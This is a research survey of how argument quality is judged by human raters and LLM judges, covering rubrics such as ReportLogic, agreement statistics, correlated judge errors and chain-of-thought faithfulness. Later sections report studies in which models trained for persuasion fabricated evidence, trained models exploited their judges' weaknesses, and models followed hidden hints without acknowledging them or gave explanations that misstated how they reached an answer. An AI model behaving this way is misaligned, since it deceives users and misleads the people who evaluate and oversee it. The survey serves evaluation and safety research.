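Suppose a retired firefighter tells a city council: "Last winter I carried a six-year-old boy out of a flat where an e-scooter battery had caught fire. He will have the scars for life. Ban e-scooters from every block of flats in this city." The speaker is credible, the story is moving and the demand is clear, so the speech may well win the vote. But it isn't cogent, because although the story is true and relevant, one fire doesn't show how often these batteries catch fire, or whether a ban would work better than a rule about where to charge them. It also isn't reasonable, because it ignores the obvious objection that some residents need their scooters to get to work. An engineer who read out ten years of fire statistics could make a cogent argument and still lose the vote.

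A benchmark in which people choose the argument they find more convincing therefore measures effectiveness. Training a model to raise that score could teach it to tell better stories.

To see whether people can separate the dimensions, Wachsmuth and colleagues had three annotators score 320 short texts from online debates. The annotators rated each text from 1 to 3 on the three main dimensions, their eleven components and overall quality. For the pair who agreed most on each dimension, alpha was 0.44 for cogency, 0.45 for effectiveness and 0.50 for reasonableness. Using only the best pair makes agreement look higher than it was among all three. In an earlier pilot with simpler guidelines, alpha among seven of the researchers was at most 0.22 on any dimension.

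At least two of the three annotators gave the same cogency score to 91.8% of the texts. But if they had picked scores at random, in the same proportions as the final scores, at least two would have matched on about 90%.

The scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81. Some correlation is expected because good reasons help to persuade people, but the annotators may also have let a general impression influence both scores. Few of the texts would have tested how the annotators scored replies to objections, because only one of the 304 that all three considered argumentative got the top majority score for answering likely counterarguments. Wachsmuth (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, later predicted human scores on 15 quality dimensions from the text alone with moderate success, but warned that a length bias in the scored texts weakened the result.

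### ReportLogic

The most detailed recent rubric is for research reports that AI agents write after searching the web. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) defines logical quality as how well a reader can trace, understand and verify the analysis, and divides this quality into three layers and eight dimensions.

| Layer | Dimension | What the raters compare |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Task alignment and claim clarity | Does the report answer the question with a clear position? |
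| Organisation | Global coherence | Do the sections have clear roles in one overall argument? |
| Organisation | Internal consistency | Are the numbers, definitions and positions compatible? |
| Flow | Concept introduction and transition | Does the report explain new ideas before it relies on them? |
| Flow | Local coherence | Does each passage lead to the next? |
| Support | Evidence sufficiency and relevance | Do the main claims have specific, relevant evidence? |
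| Support | Warrants and causal reasoning | Does the report explain why the evidence supports its conclusions? |
| Support | Qualifiers and counterpoints | Does it state limits, uncertainty and alternatives? |

Only the rubric's support layer comes from Toulmin's model of argument, so a tidy report with a weak argument can still score well on several dimensions. The rubric also doesn't measure factual accuracy, which other benchmarks do.

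Zhao and colleagues took questions from existing benchmarks and from two question-and-answer sites, Quora and Zhihu. They excluded political questions, which cover many of the subjects people argue about most. Four language models wrote the reports. Experts compared 1,572 pairs of these reports, because comparing two arguments is often much easier than rating one, as Wachsmuth notes in *Assessment of the Quality of Argumentation*.

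For each pair, Claude 4.5 Sonnet received the question, both reports and the definitions of the eight dimensions. For every dimension, it wrote a specific question for the experts, a good and a bad example, and a hint about where to look in the texts. In the sample Zhao and colleagues gave Claude to imitate, the question for the experts is which report gives more specific evidence that a carbon tax reduces emissions and explains how this evidence justifies the conclusion. The good example cites data from particular countries and explains how the tax changes what firms do, while the bad example only asserts that the tax works.

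Three trained experts then read each pair independently and chose report A, report B or a tie, both on each dimension and overall. The majority decided, and another expert settled cases where all three differed. The experts judged the overall result separately instead of averaging the dimensions, so one fatal flaw could outweigh seven good dimensions, but each expert had to decide how much such a flaw should count.

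To measure the rubric's effect, three experts compared 200 pairs under three conditions: with no rubric, with a general rubric that only defined the eight dimensions, and with the specific rubrics Claude had written.

| Instructions | Pairs of experts giving the same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 70.1% | 0.37 |
| General rubric | 78.7% | 0.67 |
| Specific rubric | 81.7% | 0.71 |

Kappa nearly doubled although raw agreement rose by less than 12 percentage points, partly because the spread of verdicts changed. The published figures imply that the experts used the three possible verdicts more evenly with the specific rubric than without a rubric, which lowered the agreement expected by chance from about 53% to about 37%. If the spread had stayed the same, 81.7% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.61. The rubric still helped a good deal, but by less than the rise in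 kappa suggests.

Most of the gain also came from the general rubric. The specific rubrics added three points of raw agreement. With 200 pairs, some of that gain could be luck, but the specific rubrics did at least as well as the general one on all eight dimensions.

Agreement on internal consistency was much lower than on anything else, with a kappa of 0.35 under the general rubric and 0.42 under the specific one. Readers can miss a contradiction, even though it seems more objective than a weak warrant. One report divided China's households into social strata and gave four of the shares as 1%, 10%, 45% and about 25%. It put another stratum at about 80 million households, which is 25% of the total its other figures imply. These five shares add up to about 106%, without the richest stratum. Each number looks plausible alone, and an expert who didn't add them up would miss the error.

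As with rare fallacies, the low kappa could also have a statistical cause if most pairs tied on consistency. For the separate dimensions, Zhao and colleagues report only kappas, so either explanation is possible.

### Does agreement make the verdicts right?

Raters who all look for the same thing will agree more often, whether or not it is the right thing. Suppose three experts each pick the better of two reports 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, any two experts agree on 68% of the pairs of reports, and the majority is right on about 90%. If a shared rubric causes all three to make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair, but the majority is right on only 80%.

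The specific rubrics carry this risk because Claude wrote them after seeing the reports. Suppose two reports discuss the town with the speed cameras, and Claude's question about evidence is which one gives more precise figures for road deaths. All three experts will probably choose the report that gives the fall from 12 to 8. The other report's remark that deaths fell just as much in towns without cameras is vaguer but matters more. The experts checked each rubric before using it and could have a faulty one replaced. But they checked whether the question fitted its dimension and whether the examples and hints were usable, and those checks would not reveal that Claude had overlooked the most important point.

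Measured agreement can rise without anyone changing a rating. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2026) used two legal experts' ratings of how well 90 summaries covered the arguments in court opinions. The experts' kappa was 0.46, and it rose to 0.605 after the researchers dropped the three summaries on which the ratings differed by more than one point. Dropping those summaries may give a cleaner test set, but it doesn't make the experts more reliable.

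At the extreme, a rubric can be a computer program, which always gives the same argument the same score. *ExecRubrics* (2026) includes code that GPT-5.5 wrote to score arguments on 14 of Wachsmuth and colleagues' dimensions. The code's cogency score depends partly on an argument's length and its use of listed words such as "because", "therefore" and "evidence". The firefighter's speech contains none of these three words, but adding "therefore" before "ban e-scooters" would supply one without improving the argument.

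But the same example is also the best defence of explicit criteria, because anyone who reads the code can see what is wrong with it and propose a change. If an expert only says that report A is better, a critic has nothing specific to dispute. With a rubric, the critic can object that the question about road deaths should have mentioned comparison towns, replace it, and see whether the verdict changes. Readers may still weigh the criteria differently, but they can find out where they disagree.

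This defence works better for the general rubric. Anyone can read its eight definitions in a few minutes, and the researchers wrote them before seeing the reports. The 1,572 pairs have 12,576 specific questions in total, which few critics will read. The general rubric produced nearly the same agreement, so it seems the safer choice for a public benchmark unless someone shows that the specific questions make the verdicts more accurate.

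One way to test that would be to give experts pairs of reports, one a deliberately damaged copy of the other, and see whether a rubric helps them choose the undamaged one. Zhao and colleagues made such pairs but used them to test language models.

### Narrow and broad questions

Agreement tends to be higher when the question is narrower. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a language model and human annotators judged whether pieces of model reasoning met 664 specific yes-or-no criteria, with a kappa of 0.76. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), models and experts judged which of two outputs was better overall, and the best model's kappa with the majority of experts was 0.44.

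The critical questions that Walton attached to his argument schemes offer another way to narrow a broad judgement. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) presents nearly 5,000 questions about 220 passages from debates and online discussions. Annotators with experience in journalism and fact-checking labelled a question useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, unhelpful if that was unlikely, and invalid if, for instance, it was off the subject or too general. Agreement between the annotators reached a kappa of 0.54 after three rounds of work on the guidelines.

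Language models that applied the same labels directly did barely better than chance, with a kappa of at most 0.1 against human judgements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better when it only had to match each new question to one that people had already labelled. Its kappa with a person doing the same matching was 0.57, but about a third of the new questions had no match. After the researchers added more labelled questions, its kappa with full human labels was 0.41. The model was therefore much more reliable at matching questions that asked for the same information than at judging whether a question could weaken an argument.

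Results are mixed in education, where rubrics have a longer history. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) used 103 criteria to score 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine. On 91 of the criteria, replacing one human rater with the best-performing model and prompt maintained or raised agreement. But the researchers had tried 523 prompt configurations, and picking the best of so many tends to make the result look better than it is. They conclude that checks against human ratings are still necessary.

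In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*, Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues (2026) had language models score 35 student essays on six criteria, including logic and correctness. They conclude that the models generally align with human raters, though all but one of the models reached only 0.33 on AC2, an agreement statistic related to AC1.

In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin had models compare pairs of arguments on Wachsmuth and colleagues' three main dimensions. The best model, Llama-70B, gave the same answer as a human rater on 53% of pairs, while always choosing the first argument would have matched on 47%. They report a kappa of 0.49 for Llama-70B, but the same calculation gives random guessing 0.29, when it should give 0. If the model chose the first argument, the second and a tie about as often as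 people did, its ordinary kappa would be close to 0.2. Only one person judged each pair, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

### How closely do models follow the experts?

Zhao and colleagues gave 16 language models the same specific rubrics as the experts. Each model judged each pair of reports twice, once in each order, and was counted as correct only if it matched the experts' verdict both times. A judge that tossed a coin each time would be right on 25% of the pairs that had a winner.

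They also trained their own judge, LogicJudge, on nearly 30,000 pairs for which three strong models (o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had given the same verdict in both orders. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | DeepResearch questions | Zhihu | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicJudge | 74.5% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 73.5% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 62.8% | 71.6% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.6% | 70.8% | 34.0% |
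| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with longer reasoning | 65.7% | 41.9% | 68.0% |

LogicJudge did best on all three sets, but only narrowly. Its lead over Qwen3-Max on the DeepResearch set was a single pair out of 102. GPT-4.1's result on Quora shows that a judge can work on one set of questions and fail badly on another. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Zhao and colleagues tested four models with and without it on the three sets, and it lowered agreement in seven of the twelve comparisons. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

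Comparing a judge with experts who used the same rubric cannot reveal a fault in the rubric, because both followed Claude's questions. The damaged reports are a stronger test because the right answer is known. Gemini 2.5 Pro altered 300 reports, and two annotators checked the changes. Some changes damaged a single dimension. For example, one report described a new way of recording financial transactions as having the "potential" to create better markets but facing significant challenges. The damaged version called the new markets "inevitable" and mentioned only minor adjustments. A judge failed if it did not prefer the original on the damaged dimension.

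Other changes, such as padding, extra headings, or labeling existing statements "evidence", affected only presentation. For these, a judge failed if it preferred the altered version. Padding misled the judges most consistently, and added hedging had the least effect. LogicJudge resisted most of the changes, but length still influenced it, and it often missed damage to local coherence.

The reasoning model o3 was unusually likely to overlook damaged warrants and broken links between neighbouring passages. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it fills in the missing steps. The test recorded only the model's verdicts, so this explanation is a guess, but it would fit the finding that GPT-4 is good at supplying warrants.

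Human readers fill in missing steps too, and they are often right to. One report in the study says that the growth of the biomedical industry has raised demand for machines that break open cells, but doesn't explain why. An analyst who follows that market may need no explanation, while an investor new to it might need one. Before a rubric can penalise a missing warrant, its designers have to decide which of these readers the report is for.

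## How far can language models be trusted to judge arguments?

An LLM judge is a language model that scores other models' output. Suppose one scores the speed-camera passage ten times and gives it 8 out of 10 each time. The scores are consistent, but they are too high if the judge fails to detect the missing comparison with other towns.

Social scientists call a measurement reliable if it is consistent, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. (Logicians use "valid" in a different sense.) *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to LLM judges. Averaging many scores reduces the random errors that make a judge less reliable, but not the systematic errors that make it less valid.

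Developers usually validate an LLM judge by showing that its scores correlate with people's. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human scores may be poor or may measure something else. Their example is SummEval, a widely used set of summaries with human ratings. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries. Later studies had LLM judges use other scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and look at summaries one at a time or in pairs. One study gave no definition of fluency, and another told the judge that one star meant "disfluency", a term for a speech problem. The judges and the people were answering somewhat different questions, so a high correlation between their scores is hard to interpret.

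Argument quality is harder to define than fluency, and people also make systematic mistakes when judging it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people gave relatively high marks for logic to hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, while language models were most lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. A language model that matched those people's ratings perfectly would therefore overrate hasty generalisations.

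### Judges that share mistakes

Many benchmarks take the majority verdict of several language models, but those models can all make the same mistake. They learn from much of the same text, and developers then train them on similar examples of good answers. If those examples tend to be written confidently, two models may both rate a confident bad argument above a hesitant good one.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far judges' errors overlap. They showed the judges pairs of chatbot answers, each with a known better answer, and calculated ρ, the average correlation between the errors of any two judges. For n judges,

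effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two prompts. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.206, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206)).

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, each choosing the better answer in 91% to 93% of pairs. But their errors correlated at 0.56, which made the three models equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone. It would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent.

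Shared training data is a plausible explanation for the errors judges have in common, but Hossain and colleagues could not establish the cause. In their main test, judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more overlap between models from the same developer. Mixing strong and weak judges helps somewhat. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel was still slightly less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

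Comparing judges with one another cannot fully solve this problem. A judge that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a shared and consistent error produces no contradiction. Detecting such an error requires labels from a source other than the judges. Even with those labels, it may be unclear why the judges disagree with them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of automated judge agreed with each other more than with human raters. The judges may have shared a fault, or the raters may have followed unwritten conventions.

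### Can judges find a planted flaw?

A more direct test is to plant flaws in the reasoning, as Zhao and colleagues did with research reports. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 60 conceptual errors in solutions to engineering problems, leaving the final answers alone. Each error misstated a rule, criterion or formula without changing any digit. The judges saw each damaged step and, separately, the original step. A judge got credit only if it flagged the damaged version and not the original, so flagging everything would have scored zero. None of the four judges labelled more than about a third of the flaws as errors. Counting the catch-all label "Other" raised the best result to 33 of 60.

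LLM judges may also fill in missing steps, as Zhao and colleagues suspected of o3. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model solving a puzzle concludes that a system is "controlled" because it is "operational" and has "dispensers". The puzzle contains a rule connecting these properties, but the model's solution never cites it. The LLM judges accepted the step, but a formal checker rejected it.

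Judges can miss more flaws in longer texts. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) applied the same idea to nearly 150 full papers and found that automatic reviewers failed to detect the faulty reasoning in them.

A judge can also reach the right verdict without pointing out the flaw. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models acted as court judges and read lawyers' arguments that contained a planted error. Only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings adopted the error, but just 9% corrected it. That rose to 25% when the prompt stated a duty to correct errors. Claude Opus 5 improved from 53% to 84%, while two other models did not improve. The low adoption rate doesn't prove that the models checked the lawyer's argument, because they may have remembered the real case. A benchmark that needs to count flaws should therefore test whether its judge names them,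 as well as whether the judge's verdicts are right.

### Layout, order and length

Some changes to a text should not affect its score. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four judges on several such changes. Their material included argumentative essays by school students, scored from 1 to 6. The researchers changed the layout (by adding blank lines, extra spaces or indentation), paraphrased the essays, and made them longer or shorter. On the essays, the judges did worst on average when only the layout had changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to 40% of the paraphrased essays.

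That 40% is weaker evidence than it looks. Each test used about ten essays, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Dev and colleagues also compared each verdict with the score they expected rather than with the judge's own score for the original essay. A judge whose original score already differed from the expected one would therefore fail the paraphrase test even if the paraphrase didn't change its score. Most misses were also small, and the judges' average error on the essays was between 0.23 and 0.48 points.

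A judge's choice between two arguments can depend on the order in which it sees them. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, constructed 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, and showed each pair in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B chose the answer in the same position both times for 58 of the 60 pairs. Qwen2.5-14B did this for 32 pairs and chose the same answer in both orders for another 27. Both models almost always preferred one of two equally good answers, but combining the results from both orders would cancel out nearly all of Llama's preferences and just over half of Qwen's.

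Usami and colleagues also gave judges pairs of identical answers. Two larger Qwen models correctly declared a tie in all 102 cases. The same models then judged pairs in which one answer was better and the lengths differed by at most 20 words. With a neutral prompt, they chose the better answer 82% and 87% of the time. With a stricter prompt, the figures were 59% and 79%, counting ties as misses. A judge could pass the test with identical answers by calling every pair a tie, so the test is of little use unless the judge also has to tell good answers from bad ones.

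A judge may also favour its own text. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues that found this preference, but it does not appear everywhere. In *EngTrace*, removing the judge from a model's own family changed that model's score by at most 0.006. The judges on that panel were still poor at catching errors. Excluding the answers of Llama 3.1 70B, each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it saw.

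### Does the critique support the verdict?

Many judges write a critique along with their verdict, and a sensible critique can make the verdict look trustworthy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether critiques support their verdicts in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met particular criteria. A larger model then checked whether each critique justified its verdict.

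In seven of eight settings, critiques matched verdicts more often when the judge gave the verdict first. This order also produced the most accurate verdicts in five of the eight. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a bad critique can mislead a weak judge if it comes before the verdict. But it may also be easier to write a critique that fits a verdict already given, so better consistency is not evidence of better reasons.

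Asking a judge about all its criteria in one call is cheaper, but it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made repeated verdicts less consistent in seven. The study measured accuracy against the majority verdicts of three other language models, so it would have counted a mistake as correct if those models shared it with the judge.

Larger models also give scores that don't match their written reasoning. Dev and colleagues had to replace Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one of their tests because it often did this.

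Even a critique that fully supports its verdict can be wrong. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) includes an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Replying that the first premise contains an "ought" is weak, because that premise only reports what Dahlia believes. A better reply is that the second premise brings in morality, because it implies that her moral beliefs are true.

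Three experts scored the weak reply between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 scored it 0.9 and explained at length that the first premise contains a hidden moral claim. The explanation matched the score, so checking whether the two were consistent would not have flagged a problem.

### Judging arguments about contested questions

Philosophers can often agree on whether a particular objection is any good, even if they may never agree on whether an action's consequences are all that matters morally. Cooper and colleagues used this idea to build a dataset of positions on subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety, along with critiques of them. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target, how correct and clear it is, how much of it is irrelevant, and whether it sticks to one issue, and they also gave it an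 overall score. For instance, four experts gave one critique of approval voting overall scores between 0.27 and 0.35.

To compare two sets of ratings of a reasonably clear critique, the researchers calculate a weighted gap:

gap = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × irrelevance + 0.05 × single issue

Each term on the right is the absolute difference between the two raters' scores. For the weak reply about Aunt Dahlia, Claude's scores differed from those of the main rater, Emery Cooper, by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on centrality times strength, and 1 on correctness. The gap was therefore 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73.

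The average gaps from Cooper's first ratings show how close GPT-5, the best model tested, came to the other experts.

| Expert | Critiques in common with Cooper | Expert's average gap | GPT-5's average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5's judgments were 28% to 50% further from Cooper's than the other experts' were. The experts' own disagreement limits what this comparison can show about any judge, because a model that came closer to Cooper than her colleagues did might only be copying her particular habits.

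Discussion brought the experts' ratings closer together. Four to six experts rated 52 critiques, then discussed their disagreements in meetings for seven or eight hours. They were not supposed to change a rating just because others disagreed. Each expert's ratings differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the meetings and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. GPT-5's ratings differed from that average by 0.17. In one case, the experts largely agreed on the strength of a critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion, which supports the idea behind the dataset.

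Most of the experts' large initial disagreements came from different readings of the text or different views of how much detail a refutation needs. Others arose because the experts assumed readers with different background knowledge. For example, one position is that selecting an embryo that will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn, and a critique of it is that an act is wrong only if it harms a particular person. Many people find this critique strong at first, but it is weaker for a reader who knows the standard objections to that principle.

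The raters were also a small group, mostly the dataset's creators, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have agreed less. The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. Epoch AI reports that the dataset's creators put the highest achievable correlation with the experts' average rating at about 0.85. A model that reached 0.85 would match these experts about as well as the dataset can measure, but it might still make the same mistakes they do.

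Newer models are better at judging arguments. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* compares models by how often they rank two critiques in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that experts scored far apart. In a small test, Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050, half that of the open model Qwen 3.6-27B.

Results on ordinary student essays are less encouraging. In the small study by Adewumi and colleagues, students agreed with the teacher's marks more closely than any model did.

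### Training a model to please a judge

Developers can use a judge's scores as rewards when training a model, so if the judge overrates a certain kind of bad argument, the model will learn to produce more such arguments. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed this with human judges in 2024, when training on people's approval made a model better at convincing them that its answers were right but no better at answering correctly.

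LLM judges have the same weakness. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, using scores from judges that reason before scoring. The model learned patterns that much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1, rated highly.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues rewarded models for persuading another model. The study uses historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model acts as prosecutor and gets a fixed list of evidence. Another acts as a juror and reports how likely it is to convict. The prosecutor has three turns, and its reward is almost entirely the rise in that probability.

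With jurors whose belief started at 10%, training increased the average rise in belief from 49 to 86 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and from 37 to 86 for Qwen3-8B. It also increased invented claims from about one per trial to more than six. In a case about a killing during a ghost scare in 1804, one invented claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. Honest tactics such as appeals to logic were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication.

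The researchers tried several remedies. Describing the acceptable and unacceptable tactics in the prompt reduced the unacceptable ones by 6% to 14% before training, but the benefit faded during training. The models also learned to recognise invented claims almost perfectly when taught to do so, but they still used about as many unacceptable tactics as before.

Subtracting points for each unacceptable tactic worked better, reducing the number of such tactics by 55% to 57%, or by 61% to 72% when the models had first learned from honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini. However, persuasiveness also improved much less, and distortions of the evidence were harder to remove than coercive tactics such as threats.

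These reductions may be too optimistic, because the same model played the juror, identified the tactics to penalise, and counted them afterwards, so the count could omit tactics that it fails to recognise. The experiment also rewarded belief rather than a score for argument quality, so it doesn't show how much fabrication a good rubric would cause. But rewarding a quality score would carry a similar risk wherever an invented fact makes an argument look better supported.

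A higher score after training does not show that the judge was accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that having GPT-OSS-20B rate each criterion from 0 to 10, instead of answering yes or no, gave better results after training in seven of eight comparisons. Yet the 0-to-10 ratings were less accurate in all four settings, although the researchers calculated accuracy somewhat differently for the two formats. Finer ratings produce fewer ties, so training has more differences to learn from, even if some ratings are wrong.

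Another remedy is to improve the judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that Qwen 3.6-27B gave at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques that an expert had scored at 0.1 or below, and to 10% of equally bad critiques written by people. After training on expert ratings, the judge gave no critique in either group such a high score. On one held-out set, its ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and to 0.053 with longer training. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it did not depend on exact phrasing. Nobody has yet tested what happens when a model is trained against this improved judge, but the researchers expect that the model would learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

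### What to ask of a judged benchmark

A benchmark that uses an LLM judge should report how well the judge does on arguments that people have labelled, and how well those people agreed. A correlation of 0.7 with experts leaves a lot of room for improvement if the estimated ceiling is 0.95, but very little if it is 0.75. The labelled arguments should also resemble the ones the benchmark scores, because good results on chatbot answers or maths problems are weak evidence that the judge can score essays on rent control.

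The benchmark should include arguments with flaws planted in their reasoning, along with the original versions, which show how often the judge objects to sound arguments. With 100 planted flaws, a detection rate of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a useful judge from one that catches a third of the flaws.

If the judge compares arguments in pairs, evaluators should show it every pair in both orders and report how often its choice changed with the order. They should also test the effect of length. Pairs of nearly equal length show whether the judge can recognise the better argument when length gives no clue, and padded copies of the same argument show whether extra words raise its score.

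Finally, readers should look for agreement on each criterion and type of task, and for the number of examples behind each figure, since kappa can be low when a label is rare. Usami and colleagues tested one judge on 485 further pairs, and it passed their overall standard with both the neutral and the strict prompt. But on the 154 pairs that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions, the judge chose the better answer only 58 times with the strict prompt.

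## Does the written argument show how the model reached its answer?

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added the digits column by column and carried the one, as children learn to do at school. Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation inside the model and found that it had partly used a kind of look-up table for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this as an example of a good explanation that leaves out how the model got its answer. The school method is a correct argument for 95, so a rubric or a step checker would pass it.

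Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it describes what produced the answer. They mostly study the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the written steps. If part of the prompt affects the answer directly, the steps may look like adequate reasons but have little to do with the answer.

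An explanation's faithfulness is separate from the quality of its argument. If a model guesses and then writes "I guessed", its explanation is faithful but contains no argument. Barez and colleagues blur this distinction slightly by including sound reasoning among their four conditions for a faithful explanation, although they concede that a model can itself reason badly. The other three conditions are that the steps affect the answer, that the answer depends on them, and that the text includes every important influence.

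*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early test that cuts off a model's reasoning after each sentence and has the model answer at that point. If the model already gives its final answer halfway through, the remaining steps did not produce it. Those steps may still accurately describe how the model reached the answer, much as a person can decide quickly and then explain the decision honestly.

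### Hints that change the answer

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always (A). One question, reproduced in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), asks whether the sentence "LeBron James took a corner kick" is plausible. It isn't, because James plays basketball, but option (A) was "plausible". Such biases cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36%. The models wrote detailed reasons for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

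In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer in prompts and measured how often models wrote that they had used the hint when it changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference.

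The definition of acknowledgement affects the overall rate, which was 82.6% with a second classifier. This classifier counted any match for phrases such as "professor believes" as an acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
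| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from a database without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is the hint that models acknowledge most often by the second method but second least often by the first, where only their own supposed earlier answer ranks lower. A model may mention that a professor favours (B) and then argue for (B) on other grounds, without saying that the professor's opinion changed its answer. Young compared the two classifiers with each other but not with human labels, so it is unclear which is more accurate.

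Final answers mention hints much less often than the reasoning before them does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword search of 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, and in another 11.8% it appeared in neither. A benchmark that scored only final answers would therefore miss the hint in about two thirds of these cases.

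Newer models still follow hints without mentioning them, at very different rates. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models on science questions that each model could usually answer. They measured how often a model chose the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer when given no hint. For a simple hint, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5.

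The researchers also tried hints that the model had to work out, for example by doing arithmetic. For most models, the rate of following a hint without disclosing it then fell almost to the level without a hint. For GPT-5.5, it was 5 points above that level. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed these hints often but nearly always disclosed them. Undisclosed following probably fell because a model that needs written steps to decode a hint leaves evidence of doing so, though some models may have failed to decode it. Outsiders see only a summary of the reasoning of closed models such as GPT-5.5, and that summary could omit a mention of the hint.

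For arguments about policy or medicine, the simple hints are probably the better comparison, because a model needs no arithmetic to identify which conclusion a user would like.

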